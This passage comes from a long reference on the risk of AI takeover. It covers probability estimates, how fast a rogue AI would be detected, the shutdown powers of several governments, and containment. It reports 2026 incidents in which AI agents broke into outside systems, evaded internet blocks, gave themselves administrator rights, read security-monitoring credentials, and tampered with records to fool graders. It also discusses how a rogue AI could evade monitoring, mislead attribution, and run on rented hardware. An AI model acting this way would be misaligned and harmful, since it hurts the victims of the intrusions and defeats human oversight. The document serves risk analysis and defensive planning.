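Other shared causes can remain, such as a long blackout, which would slow the response and weaken the defences on most routes, so it may need its own calculation. But there is good reason not to add many such refinements. Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of possible correlations grows much faster than the number of parameters, from 10 pairs for five parameters to 45 for ten. The experts at their workshop also doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when data are scarce, since it can make a guess look precise.

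### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* uses a longer chain of six probabilities to cover the whole risk up to 2070. Each is conditional on the earlier premises being true. These figures date from before Carlsmith raised his overall estimate. Nate Soares disagreed with most of them in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and gave rough figures of his own.

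| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Some agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 95% |
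| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | about 5% | about 69% |

Premise 5 is the one about society's defences. Carlsmith reasoned that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, is very far from the defeat of humanity, but that a world which had let matters go that far would be in a dire position. Soares thinks few AIs would be able to do that much damage but unable to defeat humanity. He argues that capabilities might pass through that range in a weekend, so the world would probably never get a warning on the trillion-dollar scale. He also expects society to waste any warning it does get, citing the lack of reform after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith disagreed that society would waste a warning. He replied that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening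 to bomb each other's data centres.

He found the argument about the narrow range more persuasive, and said he had been thinking of revising premise 5 to link the two kinds of outcome more closely. Replacing only his 40% with Soares's 95% would raise the product from 5% to 12%, so most of the gap between their estimates has little to do with defence.

Carlsmith's remaining 60% allows for decades of reform, which makes it too high as an estimate of P(defence). But premise 4 also restricts it to cases where the damage has already passed a trillion dollars, which makes it too low because it excludes every attack that someone stopped early. Nobody knows which error is larger.

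### Whether long chains mislead

Yudkowsky rejects this style of estimate. He calls the error the *multiple stage fallacy* and illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance.

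Yudkowsky thinks the mistake was to judge the later stages without imagining that Trump had already won the earlier ones. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than anyone had thought. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes him as saying that even people who know they should raise the later probabilities find it hard to raise them enough. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Yudkowsky recommends never using the method.

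Soares made the same criticism of Carlsmith. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method. Carlsmith had included a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence against the objection, because he deliberately tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions.

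A better defence of the method is that multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, so any fault must lie in the numbers or in treating an optional step as a required one. Some claims do need several things to happen, such as Carlsmith's example that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Merging the steps would hide how unlikely the claim is. He also argues that if one underlying factor drives several premises, a good argument makes that factor a separate premise. The joint model does this with the response.

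The bias can push estimates of defence in either direction. Suppose the defenders have to complete four steps and a cautious forecaster gives each one 50%. The defence then succeeds 6% of the time. If the same forecaster instead lists four steps that the AI has to complete, again at 50% each, the defence succeeds 94% of the time. Neither figure rests on evidence about AI or society. Soares recommends breaking both survival and catastrophe into required steps and then reconciling the two results. Carlsmith found this helpful but noted that people could survive without completing every step on Soares's list, so forecasters need to check whether each step is necessary.

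Yudkowsky's advice to abandon the method goes too far here, because there is no more reason to trust a single direct guess about an unprecedented conflict. A sensible check is to estimate r stage by stage, then estimate directly how many of ten such attacks the authorities would contain in time, and look for a forgotten shared factor if the answers differ. Jackson and colleagues recommend doing this on a larger scale by building several models with different structures. Differences between the models' results show which assumptions matter most. Even when the probabilities are very different, the same protective measure may help most in every model.

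## How soon an attack would be noticed and traced

The first factor in the race formula depends on how long a hostile AI can act before anyone realises what is happening. Until 2026, estimates of this delay had to rely on cases of human intruders. There are now a few cases of AI agents breaking into other people's computers without orders. In the best documented case, staff saw signs of trouble weeks before they understood what the signs meant.

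### Who would see what

While an AI runs on its developer's machines, the developer is best placed to notice an attack, because it can record every command and usually also the reasoning the model writes out before acting. Somani and colleagues note that detection relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders.

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes how such monitoring can fail. The company's agents first wrote a stray file to an internal software server on 20 April, and by 12 May they were leaving messages for one another there. On 26 May they used the server to get round a block on internet access. At about that time, an OpenAI team saw both the messages and some forbidden internet use. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm because agents were scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the scanning to a hacking test and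 advised that there was no need to stop it.

The agents then overloaded the server, which failed on 4 July. After discovering that the agents had given themselves administrator rights, responders rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The managers in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Four days later, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

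OpenAI's alarms worked, but its staff misread them. The company has since extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI is making the claim in hindsight. The system also covers only OpenAI's own machines, so it could not monitor an AI that had copied its weights elsewhere and was running there.

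Everyone else sees less. A victim has the logs of its own systems. A cloud provider knows who rents its hardware and how they pay, but normally doesn't inspect what they run. Intelligence services watch foreign networks. Users, researchers and journalists sometimes come across odd behaviour in public.

Few of these parties have to tell the others anything. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, but a loss of control counts as one only if it injures or kills someone. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told an Australian inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

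### The incidents of 2026

In June an OpenAI agent was researching government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When it had trouble getting the figures, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the agent reached internal files and credentials, but that OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* says that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced similar incidents to badly configured tests that left a model connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations in tests going back to April.

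A dash in the table stands where there is no firm date.

| Case | Break-in | Discovery | Developer tells victim | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | about 11 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August, by OpenAI | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
| Anthropic, three organisations | from April | — | — | 30 July, by Anthropic |
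| Meta, unnamed company | — | — | — | August, first by the press |
| Google | — | — | — | by October |

Hugging Face noticed its intruder quickly. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on about the day the break-in began. Hugging Face took nine more days to learn whose agents had broken in. Even same-day detection was late for Hugging Face, since the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

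The Medicare break-in was noticed and reported far more slowly. OpenAI discovered it after 54 days, in a review of old test records that it began after the Hugging Face attack. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI then waited another 30 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at a public inbox for reports of security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), they read the email on 11 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency responsible for national cyber defence and signals intelligence, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The Directorate therefore heard about the break-in 89 days after it happened, and the public after 98.

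Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the break-in, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why. Australia found out only because the agent had run on OpenAI's machines and OpenAI had kept the records. If an escaped AI had broken in from rented hardware, there might have been no email to alert the government.

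In Anthropic's case, the public disclosure came 91 to 120 days after the earliest break-in, depending on the day in April. Meta confirmed its case only after the news site The Information reported it.

### How long human intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is how long an intruder spends in a network before being detected. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the investigations.

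This median covers very different kinds of intruders. Many criminals want a ransom and have to reveal themselves to get it. The median was 122 days for spies and also for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false names. These workers are probably the nearest human equivalent to an AI earning money in secret. Intruders using a program called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. By the time someone found them, companies that delete their logs after 90 days could no longer tell how the intruders had got in. Mandiant attributes much of the rise in the overall median to intruders who stay on devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which security software often doesn't cover.

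Some state campaigns have lasted much longer. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, broke into telephone companies. The first public reports came in autumn 2024, but a joint advisory by several governments dates related activity to at least 2021. Volt Typhoon is the better comparison for a patient AI, because it gained access early and did little with it. It also shows that a country with large intelligence services can overlook an intruder for years.

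### Two biases in the record

All these delays come from intrusions that someone eventually found, and OpenAI is still looking for others. By early October it had warned more than 100 organisations about rogue agent activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Its review goes back to tests run in November 2025 and covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). Two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers described previously unknown activity, according to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed that attack independently, but OpenAI asked them to look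 only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

A simple model shows roughly how large this bias could be. It assumes that agents have broken into systems at a steady rate for the past 180 days, that the delays before discovery are exponentially distributed, and that the true median delay is 122 days, as in Mandiant's espionage cases. People would have found only about 37% of the break-ins so far. The median delay among those would be about 42 days, roughly a third of the true figure, because the break-ins that take longest to discover would not have been found yet.

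The agents were also looking for test answers and statistics, rather than attempting a takeover. OpenAI found that some had tried to tamper with their records to fool the automated graders, but it saw little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. An AI planning a takeover would have good reason to avoid crashing a server and to disable the alarms. Disabling the alarms may already be feasible. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for sensors of its security monitoring tool.

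Because the record includes no takeover attempt, it also understates how easily people would notice one, though this bias is probably smaller than the opposite one. A takeover requires far more activity than a search for test answers, so people would have more chances to notice the AI. OpenAI had also switched off several safeguards for its hacking tests, and it says the safeguards in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

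### Telling an AI from a state

A victim can detect an attack without knowing who is behind it. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

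OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July, as much by luck as by detective work. OpenAI had found some stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked for help in cancelling them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that both were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face did not correct its account of which third parties were involved until 30 July (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

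A rogue AI on rented machines would have no owner to make that call. Investigators usually attribute an attack to a state by comparing its tools, servers, working hours and targets with those of earlier attacks, and an AI could imitate much of this from published reports. Signs of automation don't rule out a state either, because human attackers use AI as well. Kutscher describes malicious programs that consult a language model while they run. Even if investigators are sure that software carried out an attack, they still have to find out whether a person is directing it, and the victim's logs may not contain that information. If they get it wrong, a government could confront another country while the AI continues its attack.

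### What outsiders could detect

Researchers without access to any company's systems could still pick up some traces. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists about using open-source intelligence, meaning the systematic study of public information, to detect AI systems outside human control. They list 12 kinds of trace and give priority to three methods:

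- collecting conversations that users have published in which an AI deceives or defies them
- searching public internet records for signs that an AI has made unexpected connections or copied itself
- comparing what an AI tells its operators with what it does

Of the possible sources of evidence, the interviewees had most confidence in network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models. An agent that uses one of these models has to contact one of those companies every time it reasons. Monitoring this traffic would help much less against an AI that has stolen its own weights and runs them on rented hardware, since it could reason without contacting a model provider.

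Bollinger and colleagues also recommend looking for a mismatch between ability and goal, such as the skills of a state intelligence service applied to something trivial. The Hugging Face attack fits this description, because the agents broke into a company's production systems to cheat on a test. But this clue would be missing if an AI were trying to take over, because its goal would match its skills.

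The paper proposes an international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers and works with government AI safety institutes to access closed data. It acknowledges that public information alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Companies hold the most revealing records, such as a model's internal logs, and an AI that runs entirely on local machines leaves few traces outside those machines. The paper calls all three priority methods possible with existing techniques, yet its table rates the feasibility of detecting replication as low unless regulators open up private data. The lower rating is more believable for a rogue AI that is already spreading.

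### Estimated detection times

The times below are this reference's own judgement. They run from the AI's first hostile step until someone credible to a government knows that an AI is responsible and that nobody controls it. They assume the baseline adversary, which already runs on machines its developer does not monitor. The central figure is the median, and the low and high figures are the times by which 10% and 90% of attacks would have reached that point if the delays are exponentially distributed.

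| Tier | Low | Central | High | Detected within a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 days | 45 days | 150 days | over 99% |
| 2 | 18 days | 120 days | 400 days | 88% |
| 3 | 40 days | 250 days | 830 days | 64% |

The low figure for tier 1 is close to the nine days it took to trace the Hugging Face attack, and the central figure is slightly below the 54 days in the Medicare case. A tier 1 AI would try harder to hide than that agent did, but one bad mistake by any of its hundreds of thousands of copies could expose the rest.

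A tier 2 AI should be able to hide at least as well as professional spies, so the central figure is based on Mandiant's median for espionage and the high figure on BRICKSTORM. The high figure is below Volt Typhoon's five years because that group could do very little for long periods, whereas an AI that has to win within a year cannot. No comparable case exists for tier 3. Such an AI might be invisible on computer networks, and the main reason to expect anyone to notice it is that new technology needs materials, laboratories and test sites. All three central figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

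The race formula uses the average time to notice an attack, which for an exponential distribution is the median divided by 0.69. This gives about 65, 173 and 361 days for the three tiers. If an AI needs 90 days on average to entrench itself, the chance of noticing it in time is 90 ÷ (90 + 65), or 58%, at tier 1, 34% at tier 2 and 20% at tier 3. The chance is much higher if the attack begins on the developer's own machines, where the new monitoring could reveal it within an hour, provided that the people who get the alarm believe it this time.

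## Whether governments could decide and act in time

After an attack has been traced to a rogue AI, ministers still have to believe the report, find a law that covers the case and give orders to whoever owns the machines. Decision time is the period from detection until the governments whose territory holds most of the AI's hardware have issued binding orders to shut it down or cut it off.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

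The closest thing to a rehearsal is a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025, with different participants each time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes each run as a simulated meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior members of the US National Security Council who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and participants did not have to prepare.

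In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories. Their motive is unknown.

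Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior decision-makers in the US government, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 participants in the fourth run came from government, but only one of the 12 in the third did.

In every run, the participants wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, how to coordinate with the companies that ran them, or what damage a shutdown would cause. Lacking a better list, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. In the second turn they also wanted backup systems, a private channel to China and a way to strike back at the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic-pulse weapons. One group pointed out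 that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications needed to coordinate any of this. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far.

The central finding is that participants' preferred response in the first turn depended on who was responsible for the attack. If China was responsible, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so it has to choose, and a wrong choice could be disastrous.

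A simple calculation shows why this could cause delay. Let p be the probability that a rogue AI is responsible, and suppose that China is the only other suspect. Let L₁ be the loss from treating an AI's attack as Chinese, and L₂ the loss from treating a Chinese attack as an AI's. Treating the attack as an AI's is the better choice when p × L₁ is greater than (1 − p) × L₂, that is, when

p > L₂ ÷ (L₁ + L₂)

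If a president thinks missing a Chinese attack would be three times as bad as missing a rogue AI, they would need to be at least 75% sure that a rogue AI was responsible before acting against it. One expert's certainty may not be enough to make a cabinet that confident. Enough doubt to keep the cabinet below 75% would therefore protect the AI, even if nobody was convinced that China was guilty.

Participants did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government could start on these before it had decided who was to blame, which would shorten the delay for part of the response.

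These exercises are good evidence about which choices would be difficult, but weak evidence about how long they would take. RAND chose the one-week gap between turns and then told participants who the confirmed culprit was, which a real government would have to work out for itself. Nobody judged whether the chosen responses would have worked. The researchers were also looking for missing capabilities, so their long list of them is unsurprising. The conflict between the responses is more credible because it follows from the situation and would arise with other participants too.

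### Who may order a shutdown

A US government order has once led a company to take advanced models offline, three days after their release. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive to put both models under export controls, according to The Nation Thailand's *US orders Anthropic to halt foreign access to top AI models*. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day rather than try to sort its users by nationality. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export-control powers against a particular advanced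 model.

This case was easy because the government knew which company to write to, the company obeyed, and it could switch off the machines running the models. To stop an AI running on rented or hijacked machines, a government would have to send orders to many owners, some of them abroad and some unaware that they were hosting it.

Other American powers are less suited to dealing with a rogue AI. The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Congress designed the act's core powers for steel mills and tank factories, and they are an awkward fit for disputes over AI safeguards. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire networks, but only during a war or the threat of one, and lawyers could argue for days over whether an attack by software with no state behind it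 qualifies. A judge can use a single warrant to authorise the FBI to remove hostile software from private computers across the country.

British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption of communications or energy supplies. The regulations can take effect at once but lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. No government has used this power, even during the coronavirus pandemic. The regulations could in principle apply to a data centre, but ministers would have to work out how to use them while the AI was spreading.

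The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission must first establish a serious risk and may open a dialogue with the developer. This procedure suits a dangerous product better than an attack in progress. Member states would issue most orders to data centres and network operators. China's State Council can approve temporary limits on network communications in a region to protect national security or public order. The authorities cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in 2009, so there is little doubt that they would use such powers.

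| Jurisdiction | Who gives the order | Main legal basis | Likely speed | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Commerce secretary or president | Export controls; Communications Act | Same day for a cooperative company | No law written for a rogue AI |
| United Kingdom | Ministers | Civil Contingencies Act | Hours to days | No experience of using it |
| European Union | Commission for models, member states for machines | AI Act; national laws | Weeks for the Commission | Many authorities to coordinate |
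| China | State Council | Cybersecurity Law | Hours | No authority over machines abroad |

The speeds in the table are estimates, except for the American one.

Reporting rules add delay, because a government cannot act on an incident it hasn't heard about. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* compares the deadlines. The EU's code of practice allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's new law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The developer must make all of these reports, but it may not know about a copy of its model running elsewhere.

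### Emergency plans

China has gone furthest in writing AI into its national plans. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as a danger to monitor and prevent. A guide for companies, issued that September, defines ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. But the researchers who describe these documents consider China's preparations for AI emergencies underdeveloped, and note that most of its AI rules target harmful content and ordinary security failures rather than catastrophes.

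The United States had fewer arrangements in place. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) assessed the federal government's readiness for three scenarios. In one, a developer loses control of an AI during automated AI research, and some of its employees see the danger but don't know whom in government to tell. The researchers noted that the National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. They recommended a hotline staffed by AI specialists, auditors inside the companies, a dedicated emergency unit, regular drills and a clear division of responsibility between agencies. A year later, Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks still had no consistent approach to escalation, and recommended that developers write precise escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

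On 4 October 2026 President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will review how agencies learn of AI failures and how they could respond with the powers they already have, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its first report is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. In December 2026 the government was still working out who would be notified, more than two years after Wasil and colleagues raised the question.

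The UK has had a similar gap. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned that the country had no system for reporting AI incidents, which left the responsible department without up-to-date information about what was going wrong. Better reporting would give ministers more time to use the powers they have, though it would not by itself give them new powers.

Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have also worked through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays an Axios report. One concern is how to educate Congress after a major incident. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises, but outsiders cannot judge the companies' plans without seeing them. If an attack starts on a company's own machines, its plan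 may matter more than any government's, because the company needs nobody's permission to switch the machines off.

### What changed by December 2026

The September incidents led to several promises but gave governments few powers. In the White House accord, AI companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord gives no official the right to order a shutdown. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

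The United States and China agreed in the same month to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical commitments from both governments. The planned channel is close to the private one that participants in all four RAND exercises wanted. But Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that in November, before another meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described a direct channel as a goal of the talks. At that meeting the two leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. An untested channel might prevent some days of confusion if each side believes what the other tells it.

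In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November and would cover only systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, this would exclude a model in its first year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began during such a test.

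The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would let the government halt the deployment of higher-risk models, according to *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026). On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports. As things stand, American officials would therefore have to make do with older laws.

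### The case against broad emergency powers

Powers that let governments act faster are also easier to abuse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that many American states define a disaster so broadly that a governor could declare one over AI. The governor could then suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. During the pandemic, Michigan and Pennsylvania limited their governors' emergency powers, but only after the governors had used them. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

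The institute proposes four limits for AI emergencies:

- an objective trigger, such as a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved
- approval by the legislature within a short period, such as 14 days
- a fixed end date, with a new vote for each extension
- a list of permitted measures that leaves out the most sweeping ones

It argues that none of these would stop a governor from acting in the first hours. That is true of the last three, which mostly take effect after the first order. But the trigger could prevent such early action, because an independent body would need evidence that may be in the company's private records or on machines nobody has found. A workable compromise would allow a short-term order on provisional evidence and require the independent finding for a longer one.

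The June order supports the critics' case. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way round one model's safeguards. The order also came during a legal dispute between the company and the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group, accepts that the government needs power to block models in extraordinary situations but warned against "impulse and political favoritism". If companies come to see such orders as political, they may fight the next one in court, which would delay it when speed matters most.

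Some critics don't want government to have any of this power. Senator John Kennedy wants companies to control the switch on their own models, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*. That would stop a model on its owner's machines but not a copy running on someone else's. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, recommends a middle course in which governments define the trigger and the powers in advance and use them within judicial limits. It warns that improvising everything would probably take too long in an AI crisis.

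### Fast and slow decisions in past crises

On 11 September 2001, 56 minutes after the first hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center, Ben Sliney ordered every aircraft over the United States to land, and about 4,500 did. It was his first day running the national air traffic command centre. In May 2021, an employee of the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a computer, and the company stopped its entire 5,500-mile pipeline in little more than an hour.

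Other decisions took weeks. The US Congress passed its bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. The House of Representatives had voted down the first version. The World Health Organization declared the new coronavirus an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and the British government ordered people to stay at home 53 days later.

Sliney and the pipeline's managers each controlled the whole system they were stopping and knew how to stop it. The slow decisions needed votes or agreement about uncertain evidence, and the remedies were painful. Shutting down an escaped AI would be more like the slow cases, since no single official controls all the data centres and cutting them off could disrupt hospitals and banks. Visible deaths would speed up the decision, though an AI that understood this would try to avoid causing any early on.

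The number of governments matters too. If n governments decide independently and each takes m days on average, with exponentially distributed times, the last of them decides after an average of

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) days

If each government takes five days on average, four governments would take about 10 days and ten would take about 15. In practice, governments copy one another, which would shorten these times, but they may also wait for another to go first.

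### Estimated decision times

The figures below are judgements based on these cases. Low, central and high mean the same as in the detection estimates. The last column gives the chance that, once someone has noticed the AI, governments decide before it entrenches itself, assuming it needs 90 days on average to do so.

| Tier | Low | Central | High | Decided in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
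| 1 | 2 days | 10 days | 33 days | 86% |
| 2 | 3 days | 21 days | 70 days | 75% |
| 3 | 5 days | 30 days | 100 days | 68% |

The tier 1 figure assumes that about ten governments each need around five days. This is slower than the June order but faster than the bank rescue, because the incidents of 2026 have made the danger easier to believe. The central figure for tier 2 is about twice as long, because a tier 2 AI could plant evidence against a foreign state, lobby officials under false names and read messages sent over insecure networks. The tier 3 figure is the least certain of the three, because officials might face an attack that no law or plan describes, or harm so obvious that they act within hours.

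Combining these figures with the detection estimates gives a chance of both noticing the AI and deciding in time of about 50% for tier 1, 26% for tier 2 and 13% for tier 3. If governments decided instantly, these would rise only to 58%, 34% and 20%, because most failures come from noticing the AI too late.

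## Whether the AI could be shut down and its copies removed

Once governments order a shutdown, engineers have to carry it out. Containing the AI, so that it can no longer spread or act, could take an hour or many months, depending mostly on where it is running. Eradicating it, which means removing every working copy, takes longer and may never be complete.

### An AI still on its developer's machines

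An AI is easiest to stop if it has never left its developer's data centres. Staff can end the programs that run it, cancel its passwords and disconnect the machines from the internet. They may no longer trust the software that does this, since OpenAI's agents gave themselves administrator rights on one server, but they can still unplug network cables or switch off the power inside the building. Cutting the grid supply from outside would not be enough, because batteries take over at once and diesel generators can then run for days.

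An AI model rarely runs in just one data centre. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several. Many of these belong to cloud companies, so a developer can usually stop its own programs without help but needs the cloud company to turn off the power.

The best measurement of how long it takes to contain misbehaving AI agents comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They ended the running tests and quarantined the affected virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware), according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The tests had begun on 25 July, so some agents may have been misbehaving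 for up to three days before the team noticed.

Containment took one hour, but making the tests safe enough to restart took two months, even though AISI controlled all its own machines. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It was not ready to resume most of its testing until around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

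Staff would probably contain an AI in this position within a day, with a success rate above 95% at tiers 1 and 2. But they would also have to confirm that no copy had left, using records the AI might have altered.

### What an AI needs to run elsewhere

To keep running outside its developer's data centres, an AI needs its weights, hardware powerful enough to run them, and money or stolen access to keep the hardware. In 2024 METR described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) divides the technical work into breaking into a machine, copying over the weights and the software that lets the model act, and getting the copy to run. It reports the first experiment to combine hacking with a complete copy. Earlier tests had measured the skills separately.

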